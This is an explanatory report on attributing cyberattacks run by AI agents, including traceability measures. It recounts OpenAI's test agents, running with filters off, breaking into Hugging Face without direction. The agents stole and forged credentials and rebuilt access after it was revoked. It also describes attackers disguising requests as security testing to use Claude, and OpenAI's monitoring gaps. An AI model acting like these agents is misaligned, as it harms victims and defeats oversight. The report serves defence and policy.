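Evidence from the hacked computers at first overwhelmed the FBI when it investigated Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government, military and university computers that came to light in 1998. The Defense Department joined early in 1999 and added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which analysts checked for new communications equipment. Investigators could then attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan therefore think countries with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution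 than even very capable companies. Companies such as Anthropic and Google can study their own records and whatever others share, but they can't normally tap a suspect's phone.

Lin also stresses that investigators rarely find one decisive clue. In Lin's invented case, three facts count against George, the man at the keyboard in Greece. Hackers have used George's internet address before. The malicious software on the computer George hijacked is favored mostly by Chinese hackers. Eight days before the attack, George asked about the target's security in a private online forum that an American intelligence agency had infiltrated. Each fact has other possible explanations, but together they may be enough to name George as the likely intruder.

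False clues limit how confident an investigator can be, even when every clue points to the same group. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a certain group is as likely as not to have carried out an attack, then finds three clues, each three times as likely to appear if the group did it as if it didn't. If the clues are independent, the odds that the group did it rise to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. But if an impostor who planted one clue would have planted the others too, the three together are little stronger evidence than one, and the odds are only about 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

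Lin's real example is a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant, which attributed seven years of espionage to a unit of the Chinese army. Much of the traffic came from internet addresses in Shanghai, and most of the intruders' remote connections used a Chinese keyboard setting. The victims were in industries that China had identified as strategic, and the army unit's mission and location matched the intruders'. Mandiant could not establish individual hackers' real names with certainty, so it was more confident about the responsible party than about the operators. It wrote that anyone who doubted the unit's responsibility would have to believe that a secret, well-funded organization of Chinese speakers had done the same work right outside the unit's gates.

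### Which model did the work

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 of the agents' actions to study but couldn't identify the model behind them. It noticed that the harness seemed to be based on software for security research, which was close to the truth, since the agents were taking a test of hacking skill.

Hugging Face suspected that the attacker was using either a provider's model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was running its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model, with the filters switched off. Hugging Face had reasonably assumed that someone was misusing a model, and had not listed the model's developer as a possible attacker.

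Lin wrote that the rhythm of a human intruder's typing may be unique, but that it identifies the person only if investigators have an earlier sample to compare. Otherwise, they can at most show that the same person carried out two intrusions. Models may also have recognizable habits, but outsiders had never seen OpenAI's research model at work. Hugging Face therefore had no sample of its behavior, which helps explain why the log was not enough to identify the model.

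The fewer people who can use a model, the more its name helps to identify the operator. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so its name alone would have left many possible operators. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model, so identifying it would almost have identified the company. Identifying an open-weight model does little to narrow the search because anyone can download it.

The tools from an attack can also suggest the wrong model. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model regained control of the company's package server. OpenAI found that they had used stolen key material and code that the earlier agents had left behind. An investigator who grouped attacks by their tools would have concluded that the same attacker had returned, when it was a different model from the same company.

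### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

The connection took five days to become public, and for most of that time neither company suspected it:

- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and announced that it had reported it to law enforcement.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the breach affected its data. Willison dates this contact to July 16.
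- July 19: A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. About five and a half hours later, staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs responsible. They had no sign yet of a connection with Hugging Face.
- July 20: OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account that its agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in its own response. Hugging Face added that the same storage account, and the network name of OpenAI's package server, had come up in its investigation.
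- July 21: OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack.

None of the three matches was conclusive by itself. Thieves share and sell credentials, so two unrelated intruders can hold the same ones. OpenAI therefore treated the matching credentials only as a sign that the two incidents might be the same. Somebody else could have used the storage account, because its password was in a public archive of leaked data. The name of the package server led directly to OpenAI, but OpenAI could have been another victim.

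Together, the three matches are much harder to explain as coincidences. OpenAI could also check the connection against its agents' transcripts, which most investigators of an attack never see. It later brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate the main findings.

If neither company had spoken, Hugging Face would have found the attack much harder to trace. The outside sandbox and the storage account belonged to people whose systems or credentials the agents had exploited, like Karen, the 84-year-old in Lin's story whose computer carries someone else's attack. Hugging Face's best lead would have been the name of the package server. The stolen datasets were also a useful clue, because they suggested someone interested in two particular hacking benchmarks. Police could have demanded records from the companies involved, so Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI,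 but probably after weeks or months and with less certainty.

OpenAI was in a better position to find the answer because it had the stolen credentials and the transcripts. It would probably have worked out what its agents had done once it fully investigated the July 19 alert, but the public might then have learned of OpenAI's role only if the company had chosen to reveal it. Some of the agents' code remained on a public web service for more than two months, but the people who found it were already investigating OpenAI's agents.

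Until somebody connected the attack on Hugging Face to its source, most people would probably have blamed criminals or a foreign government. Lin notes that investigators often presume malice when a computer's behavior is very unlikely to have an innocent cause. The intruders stole credentials, set up command and control and moved between clusters, which would ordinarily justify that presumption, but no person had planned to attack Hugging Face.

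### The evidence against a Chinese state group

Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Its report describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but does not give the evidence for a link to China.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of that evidence in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*:

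- The attackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
- The choice of targets closely fit the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency.
- The operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. They also appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday.

Klein added that there was other evidence that Anthropic could not disclose.

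The overlap with earlier groups could be the strongest of these clues, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing what overlapped. The targets are weaker evidence, because many intelligence services would be interested in technology companies and government agencies.

The working hours, nine hours a day for five days a week, show that the operators kept an office schedule. If the activity had been spread evenly around the clock, only 27 percent of it would have fallen within those hours. The holiday is a better clue to the operators' location than the hours are, because several other countries share China's time zone.

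American prosecutors used similar evidence in 2014, when they indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking. According to Rid and Buchanan, the officers had set their systems to check for instructions only during working hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. Rid and Buchanan point out that investigators often rely on such patterns even though attackers can easily fake them.

Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams after getting the intelligence they wanted. That division of labor fits a state agency, although criminal groups also divide their work.

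Critics soon complained that they could not check any of this. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who objected that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise or "attribution hint". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also complained about the missing indicators. Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* relates that one critic gave the report to Claude and asked whether it contained evidence of Chinese sponsorship. The answer was no, and reading the report confirms this.

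Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organizations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Anthropic had not wanted to make them public.

This answers one part of the complaint better than the other. Indicators mainly help defenders. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organization attacked with the same tools, from the same computers, can infer that it was a victim of the same campaign. The private recipients could search their own logs for these indicators, but other possible victims could not.

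Indicators would be less useful for establishing who was responsible. They might connect the campaign to a known group, but investigators would still need evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. Klein did not tell CyberScoop whether any of the companies that received the indicators agreed with Anthropic's attribution.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned whether the campaign fit a Chinese group interested only in espionage. Saade thought such a group would have built its own system instead of using a model whose American developer was likely to notice. Saade suggested that the attackers wanted publicity, perhaps to show Washington what China could do. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work than the models the group could run privately. The attackers also disguised their requests as security testing, which makes more sense if they hoped to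 avoid notice, at least for a while.

Publishing evidence can reveal how investigators work, which is a good reason to keep some of it secret. But Rid and Buchanan argue that more detail makes an attribution more credible, lets other people improve it and helps defenders. They compare the 2014 indictment with a 2012 speech in which the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, hinted that Iran was behind an attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company but offered no evidence. Anthropic accused China more directly than Panetta accused Iran, but its report gave no more evidence than he did. Anthropic's attribution is plausible, but people outside the company and its partners mostly have to take its word for it.

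### Russian comments in the code

Google drew a narrower conclusion from weaker evidence, naming neither a group nor a state. Otto reports that Google based its attribution of exploit_agent on Russian-language comments in the code. Someone involved probably read Russian, but the language is common in several countries besides Russia, so the comments don't show where that person lived.

One of the comments, in a settings file, was an instruction in Russian to enter the keys for AI models there rather than in a chat. It reads like a programming chatbot's advice to its user, though this is a guess. If so, a model may have written the comment, but the Russian would still be evidence of the language someone was using with the model.

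Fluent slang in malware is weaker evidence of a native speaker than it used to be, because language models can now write fluently in many languages. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto, and thought a non-native speaker would have been unlikely to use it. Even then, Rid and Buchanan warned that a sophisticated attacker could fake such clues fairly easily.

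The other published clues don't narrow the search much. The French websites the attackers targeted could interest criminals or a state, and the use of an AI framework doesn't help distinguish between them. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen cybercriminals adopt such systems, as well as the advanced groups that security companies often link to governments.

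Google's label therefore fits its evidence. In the same report, Google used a stronger label, "China-nexus", for another group, which was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. The label means that Google saw some connection to China.

### Clues that become weaker

The three cases partly support the claim that agents make attribution harder. The clearest example is working hours. In the 2025 campaign, Claude could work for hours after a few minutes of a person's attention. An operator who started a four-hour job at 5:50 p.m. and went home would leave traces in the victim's log until 9:50 p.m. To the victim, the operator would appear to have worked late, but Anthropic could see when the person had typed.

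Timing becomes a weaker clue as people do less of the work. The attackers in Anthropic's case had to review results and approve the next steps, so Anthropic's records still showed their office hours. Exploit_agent ran continuously, and OpenAI's agents worked through a weekend, so the timing of those attacks revealed little about when people were working.

The tools attackers habitually use are also becoming less useful for identifying them. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared unusual code that was not widely available. By contrast, the attackers in the 2025 campaign mostly used open-source tools. Investigators might recognize them again by their harness, but a model can now write that kind of software too.

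Code may reveal that an attacker used AI, as the Google Threat Intelligence Group believed was the case with a zero-day exploit it reported in May 2026. But such evidence would fit anyone who used AI in a similar way, so it does not single out the attacker. If many attackers have similar models write their code, a resemblance between two programs is also weaker evidence that the same people were behind both.

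AI agents also make the scale of an attack a less reliable clue to who carried it out. Rid and Buchanan note that few governments, and probably no other organizations, could even have tested Stuxnet, which greatly reduced the number of suspects. Klein estimated that the 2025 campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. When one operator with agents can do the work of ten people, a large, well-organized attack is weaker evidence of a large organization. In the Hugging Face attack, an extreme example, hundreds of agents divided up work that nobody had assigned to them.

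Still, some of these clues were never very strong, because human attackers have long shared tools and could always fake their working hours. Agents mostly weaken clues that careful investigators already treated with caution.

### Clues that agents leave behind

When attackers rent a model, its provider has evidence that the victim never sees. Anthropic could study the attackers' accounts, the timing of their requests and the work they gave Claude. Lin describes a similar advantage for internet service providers, which often know where their customers are and how they pay. A model provider may also know what a customer asked the model to do.

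These records are incomplete because Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. They also may not identify the attackers, since an account may be stolen or registered under a false name. Exploit_agent used both leading commercial models and models that ran on its operators' own machines. A key for a commercial model could lead investigators to an account, but no provider would have records of what the operators did with the models they ran themselves. If Saade is right that capable attackers will prefer private models, provider records will be most useful against attackers who are careless or have no good alternative to commercial models.

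Instructions to an agent can also help investigators establish motive. Rid and Buchanan observe that the code for breaking into a computer rarely shows why someone used it. A prompt may contain the reason in ordinary language, because the operator has to tell the agent what to do. Investigators who recover instructions like those in the 2026 credential theft can read what the attacker wanted instead of inferring it from commands alone.

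Agents may also write an account of the attack, as Claude did for the operators of the 2025 campaign. Investigators who obtained such notes could save a lot of work, but they would have to check the notes against other records, since Anthropic found that Claude's results were not always reliable. Attackers can also plant false instructions or notes, so a copy held by the model provider is better evidence than a file on the attackers' server.

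Whether AI agents make attacks harder to trace depends mainly on where the model runs. If attackers use a provider's model, investigators may be able to trace an attack to an account more easily than they could trace a human intruder. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators lose some of the clues a human intruder would leave and gain fewer new ones.

Even good records from an AI provider may not show who ordered an attack. Anthropic had records of how the operators used Claude in 2025, but Klein described much older kinds of evidence for a link to the Chinese state: the operators' choice of targets, their working hours and their resemblance to earlier groups.

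## What the counts of AI-driven attacks show

An attack is counted only if someone notices it, works out that AI was involved and publishes the finding. Many attacks never meet all three conditions. In autumn 2026, several governments and one independent researcher tried to describe how common attacks using AI agents had become. They generally reported an increase, but their figures measure different things.

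### The AI Hacking Incidents dataset

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and technology, built *AI Hacking Incidents* in a few weeks that autumn. He wrote in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he wanted to find out how much attackers really use AI.

The list draws on reports from model providers, security companies, governments and the press. Each entry covers one operation since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or there are credible grounds to suspect it. By November 17, 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* had 289 entries, in three grades of evidence:

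- Confirmed (146 entries): someone with direct knowledge has evidence, such as recovered prompts or the provider's own records.
- Strong (110): a credible security company or agency has inferred the use of AI from what the attackers left behind.
- Suspected (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or rests on something like the attacker's own boast.

Only one independent publisher has reported the attack in 201 of the entries. Another 57 entries have two or more such publishers, and the remaining 31 come only from other incident databases. A provider that finds an attack in its own records can therefore get a case confirmed without anyone outside the company checking it. The other databases also have gaps. MIT uses a language model to classify cases in one of them, the AI Incident Database, and notes that the database relies on submitted reports.

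The list also defines attacks broadly. It includes frauds that may not require breaking into a computer, such as a romance scam that used AI-generated pictures of Brad Pitt and an attempt to imitate the voice of Ferrari's chief executive. At least ten of the 27 entries for 2024 involve faked faces or voices.

AI assisted a person in 197 of the 289 entries (68 percent). Another 67 (23 percent) were semi-autonomous, and in 25 (9 percent) the AI ran the attack on its own. The accuracy of these classifications depends on the original reports, which sometimes leave it unclear whether a person or the AI made the decisions.

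### Why the rising share is hard to interpret

The semi-autonomous and autonomous entries are the ones in which AI did some of the attack work itself. Their share has risen quickly:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The entries are not a random sample of attacks, because publishers choose what to write about and their interests change. In a random sample, a rise from 16 to 45 percent would be far too large to attribute to chance, but here it may partly reflect changes in what gets reported. Five of the entries for February 2024 only record hacking groups using ChatGPT. Such use is probably too ordinary now to get many reports of its own, while attacks run by agents still make news.

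In 2025, the list had about one attack run partly or wholly by AI for every five AI-assisted attacks, and in 2026 it had about four for every five. If the real mix of attacks had stayed the same, the chance of an AI-run attack reaching the list, relative to that of an assisted one, would have had to rise about fourfold. Changing interest could explain some of the increase but probably not all of it. ARTEX, the hacking tool used in many of the autumn's attacks, only came out in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks.

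The total can also rise without any more attacks. Suppose victims notice half of all AI attacks, investigators recognize the AI in half of those, and somebody publishes a fifth of the recognized cases. The list would then include one attack in 20. If investigators learned to recognize AI every time, the number of entries would double.

Late reporting makes the counts for recent months too low. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on May 28 and June 9. The research group Transluce reported them to the Canadian government only on September 28. The attempts apparently failed, and Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although they resembled other activity that it had confidently attributed to the company. A count made in July would have missed them, and today's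 figures for autumn 2026 will probably grow as more reports arrive.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* gives some idea of what the list misses. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. One provider therefore banned nearly three times as many accounts in a year as the list has attacks in almost four years.

The number of accounts can differ from the number of attacks because one group may open many accounts and some users never attack anyone. Users of about 67 percent of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Users of only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between systems inside a victim's network. Both figures cover a period that ended before ARTEX appeared, so they may understate attackers' use of agents by autumn.

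### What the official figures measure

Switzerland has published the most precise official count. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the Swiss cybersecurity agency had confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Three of the attacks were on operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. Two days earlier, the agency had said that agents compromised the victims' systems in every case it knew of. It has not explained the change, which could reflect a later report of one unsuccessful attack.

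Four out of five is a poor guide to how often agents succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily. An organization that repelled an attack has less reason to report it and may not even have noticed it. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) gives a very different ratio for an October campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China. The group targeted more than 200 organizations and planted malicious software at nine of them, fewer than 5 percent. This campaign would appear once in a list of operations, more than 200 times in a list of targets and nine times in a list of serious breaches.

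A November 24 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no number. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", the agency's term for harnesses built for hacking. The NCSC sees enough attacks for its judgment to be credible, but outsiders can't tell from "a marked rise" whether attacks rose by half or tenfold.

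India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, linked AI-assisted attacks to unauthorized payments at banks and technology companies. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) explains that attackers changed business records or approvals, and legitimate payment systems then sent out the money. CERT-In did not disclose the sums or name the culprits. Its finding that attackers used teams of agents came from a separate search, so its advisory doesn't establish that agents carried out all the payment frauds.

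The evidence from Spain is a single case. In *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on September 17 that an autonomous agent had scanned a company for weaknesses and then accessed files and data. The investigation was still under way, so the account of what the agent did on its own could change.

The American warnings are the broadest in scope but contain the fewest numbers. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organizations worldwide, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. A presidential order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not identify the victims or attackers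 or announce any arrests.

A few days earlier, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went a little further, reporting in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). The alert also does not separate attempts from break-ins. It is good evidence that the attacks are real and reach government networks, but it does not show how common they are.

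Some officials count tools instead. The Swiss agency says the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online has nearly doubled since October. For ARTEX alone, The Hacker News cites a search that found 8,427 control panels exposed to the internet between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the tool's developer took down the original code. The FBI's November alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), puts the figure at over 1,600 as of early November. The 8,427 count covers nearly six months of searches, which may explain part of the gap.

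Researchers and authorized testers run these panels too, so neither number is a count of attackers. Of the 154 open-source hacking harnesses on a second list that Miessler keeps, 14 have turned up in real attacks, and only seven have been linked to confirmed breaches.

### Who reports attacks, and which ones they miss

Much of the evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), an AI-generated summary for the organization's incident monitor, relays a finding by CrowdStrike, which also investigated Vapor Panda, that AI-enabled attacks surged 89 percent. CrowdStrike sees a great many attacks, so the figure may well be right for those. But it does not separate attacks that AI assisted from attacks that agents ran.

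Model providers have mixed motives about reporting misuse. A report lets a company show that it watches for attackers and advertise how capable its model is, but it also requires the company to admit that its product helped someone commit a crime. It's hard to know which motive is stronger in a particular case.

AI providers' figures also depend on how hard the providers look for attackers. If Anthropic doubled the number of people looking, it would probably ban more accounts even if the number of attackers stayed the same. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) nonetheless cites Anthropic's study of banned accounts as evidence of a surge in attacks.

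Victims often prefer not to disclose attacks. Those that do may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced AI agent than their own failure to change a password. Publicity also affects reporting. The Swiss agency heard about all five of its cases within a few days, in a month when several governments were issuing warnings. A few months earlier, some of those victims might not have thought to report an AI attack.

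Attacks that use open-weight models leave a larger gap in the counts, because no provider sees the attackers' requests. The confirmed half of Miessler's list therefore probably overrepresents attackers who used a model from a company that monitored requests. *AI Hacking Incidents* names a model for only 119 of its 289 entries.

Better safeguards at some providers may widen the gap between the misuse those providers see and the attacks that take place. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while Western AI platforms refused to help with attacks. If many attackers switch in this way, Western providers could see less misuse even as attacks increase.

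AI agents can be easier to notice than human attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers current frameworks noisy and easy to detect. This probably raises agents' share of detected attacks. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter, in which case the number of detected attacks could fall while the threat grew.

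Even noisy agents can escape notice. According to a bulletin from Italy's national response team, each action by itself looks like normal traffic, and only the source, the rate, the order and the amount of data moved reveal the attack. A company that doesn't monitor those things may see nothing unusual. There are therefore almost certainly many more attacks than the published lists include, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating how many more.

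### Whether the attacks are new in kind

Sceptics argued from the start that AI added little to what attackers could already do. After Anthropic described the 2025 espionage campaign, an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database reported that many researchers compared AI with Metasploit and SEToolkit, two decades-old hacking tools. Such tools are useful, but the researchers thought they had never made hackers much more capable. The article also said that carrying out a complex chain of tasks with so little human help "remains elusive".

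That last point is out of date. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without anyone directing them, and the company's latest models have reliably taken over a well-defended test network. The comparison with older tools is also less convincing for agents, because an agent can decide for itself which technique to try and what to do with the result. Metasploit gives an attacker ready-made techniques, but a person usually makes those decisions.

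Government agencies now make a better version of the sceptics' case. CISA says the new frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC has found no new weaknesses being exploited in the attacks it has seen, and Martin quotes its conclusion that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany also describe familiar attacks.

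But the same agencies also say that speed and low cost can make familiar attacks much more dangerous. According to the FBI's November alert, in some intrusions with ARTEX, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. CERT-In found that in one campaign, agents had cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours.

A faster attack is more likely to finish while nobody is at work to notice it. Suppose a company's security staff work nine to five on weekdays, with nobody on call. Their longest absence is the 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, so an attack that takes three days always overlaps with a shift. An attack that takes three hours could use the same techniques, but if it starts at a random time, it has about a two-thirds chance of finishing while everyone is away.

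The low cost of AI-driven attacks changes who gets attacked. CISA says the frameworks let attackers target more organizations and try more kinds of routes into each one. A forgotten key or an unprotected service might once have gone unnoticed for years because no skilled attacker had time to look for it, but the NCSC says agents can now find one in minutes. The Swiss victims included small and medium-sized companies, and such companies may have relied, knowingly or not, on being too unimportant to attack.

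Organizations may not prevent even the attacks that are preventable. Most have known for years that they should install updates and remove old passwords, and many still haven't. Good practice may also have to change. The FBI now advises organizations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to have staff review those steps afterwards. David Chismon, who helped write the NCSC's November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

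The sceptics are right about most of the attacks that agencies have described. But their evidence comes from attacks that defenders noticed, and an attacker quietly using an unknown flaw would be the least likely to be noticed. The evidence also reflects the cheap models and freely available frameworks that attackers used in autumn 2026, and the best models can do considerably more. On December 1, a week after describing familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published another post, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

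## Records and identifiers that would make agents easier to trace

Most of the records that would help investigators trace an agent can be created with existing technology. Companies would have to keep logs for longer, give each agent its own credential, or find out more about their customers. A careful attacker can get around most of these measures, but they work better for tracing accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the company behind the agents was not trying to hide.

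### Logs that outlast the sandbox

A host could copy some records out of each sandbox while it runs and keep them for a set time after deleting the sandbox. Connection records are the most useful. They help identify the machine, but not necessarily the operator.

Connection records are cheap to keep. A host running 50,000 sandboxes at once, each making ten connections a minute, would produce 144 gigabytes of records a day at 200 bytes per record, or about 26 terabytes over six months. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing six months of records would cost roughly $520 a month. Saving every sandbox's memory would be impractical. If each sandbox had one gigabyte of memory and ran for five minutes, the host would have to store about 14 million gigabytes a day.

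How long records should be kept depends on how long attacks take to discover. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion 11 days after the first recovered action, so keeping logs for 30 days would have been enough. But the Canadian government heard about the attempts on its national library's website 111 and 123 days after they happened. OpenAI dated the first file that agents wrote to its package server to April 20, 76 days before it preserved the server's storage. Keeping records for six months would cover all of these cases.

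The copies also have to be stored where the agents can't reach them. The secrets that agents read in OpenAI's cloud systems on July 19 included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones would give some protection. It would not help against an attacker who picks a host that keeps no logs, or a host in a country where it can ignore requests for them.

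### A separate credential for each run

OpenAI had designed its research network partly to avoid "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions", but many runs shared one credential for the package server.

A company could issue a new credential at the start of each agent run and cancel it at the end. The company would record which model and harness the run used, what the task was and which employee started it. Every internal server would log the credential's number with each request. An investigator who found a suspicious request could look up the run, and responders could revoke its credential without disturbing other runs. This would identify the operator precisely, but only to people with access to the company's records.

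Taking away a shared credential does not achieve the same thing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI took one away in July, and two days later an agent rebuilt the message board with requests that carried no credential.

Large companies routinely issue credentials automatically, though every shared service has to check them. Agents could still pass their credentials to one another, as OpenAI's agents did with the ones they stole. A company can make this harder by tying each credential to the machine it was issued for, so a copy won't work elsewhere. The key that signs the credentials needs even better protection. On July 13, agents stole the package server's signing key and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the server accepted.

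### Identifiers that lead to a person or company

An outsider such as Hugging Face can't interpret a run's internal credential. Alan Chan, a researcher in AI governance, has worked with several groups of colleagues on identifiers that outsiders could interpret. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to learn where agents are operating and for whom: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

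*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the agent could look up information about it, and after an incident an investigator would know whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses tying an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company. That would directly help investigators find the responsible party, usually the hardest level of attribution.

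Later work has made the idea more concrete. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends the standards that websites already use for logins, so that an agent can prove whom it acts for and what that person has allowed. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, has promoted Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which automated programs sign their web requests so that websites can check which company operates each program.

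An attacker has no reason to give an agent such an identifier. A missing identifier proves little, because people's browsers don't have one either, and an agent using a stolen password looks like the password's owner. Websites could give identified agents more access than anonymous automated traffic, which would at least reward honest operators for signing up. But whoever issued the identifiers would gain power over who could run an agent, and small developers might find the process expensive. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses this risk of concentrating power and the risk to privacy.

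Identifiers might have helped a little at Hugging Face. On July 8, OpenAI's agents tried to fetch material about their tasks from Hugging Face through the package server. If that server had labeled its outgoing requests, Hugging Face would have had a record of OpenAI's agents looking for benchmark data three days before the break-in. But the agents launched the attack from a computer that somebody else had rented, where OpenAI's label would not have appeared.

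### Customer checks by hosts

A host usually has a customer's email address and payment details. It could also ask for proof of identity, as banks do, which would help find the responsible party. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed such checks for customers buying very large amounts of computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

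Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with people training advanced models. An intrusion needs far less computing power, so a rule that covers only the largest buyers would miss it. Checking the identity of everyone who wants to use a sandbox for five minutes would annoy many innocent customers. A reasonable compromise would be to let new customers run a few sandboxes with limited internet access, and check their identity before allowing more.

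Even perfect identity checks on Modal's customers would not have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, because the trail would still have ended at the customer whose application the agents took over. In such cases, a host helps more by reaching the customer quickly and preserving the records before a sandbox closes.

### Monitoring by the model provider

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that a break-in may be visible only in the sequence of an agent's actions. An agent may spread those actions over many sandboxes and several companies, but if it uses a provider's model, the whole sequence passes through the provider's computers.

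The provider's account records can help identify the operator, and its transcripts can identify the model. Monitoring software can also read the agents' reasoning and actions as they happen and alert staff.

OpenAI had this kind of software before July and was using it to monitor many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal programming agents. The main problem was that it wasn't monitoring the evaluations that led to the attack.

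Wider monitoring takes a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers. A smaller company might find that cost harder to absorb. Keeping transcripts without having a model read them takes much less computing power, and is enough for an investigation that begins after the attack.

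### Direct sharing of evidence

Companies that suspect they are investigating the same attack can compare their findings. In the Hugging Face case, the first match came from stolen credentials. The two companies could have compared these without revealing them if each had hashed every credential and shared only the hashes. Long, random credentials are practically impossible to recover from their hashes, but short passwords can be guessed.

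Sharing records between companies can connect all three levels of attribution, since one company may know which machine was used and another may know who the operator was. Sharing costs little beyond staff time and legal advice. The larger obstacles are that a company may have to reveal its own mistakes and must first know whom to ask.

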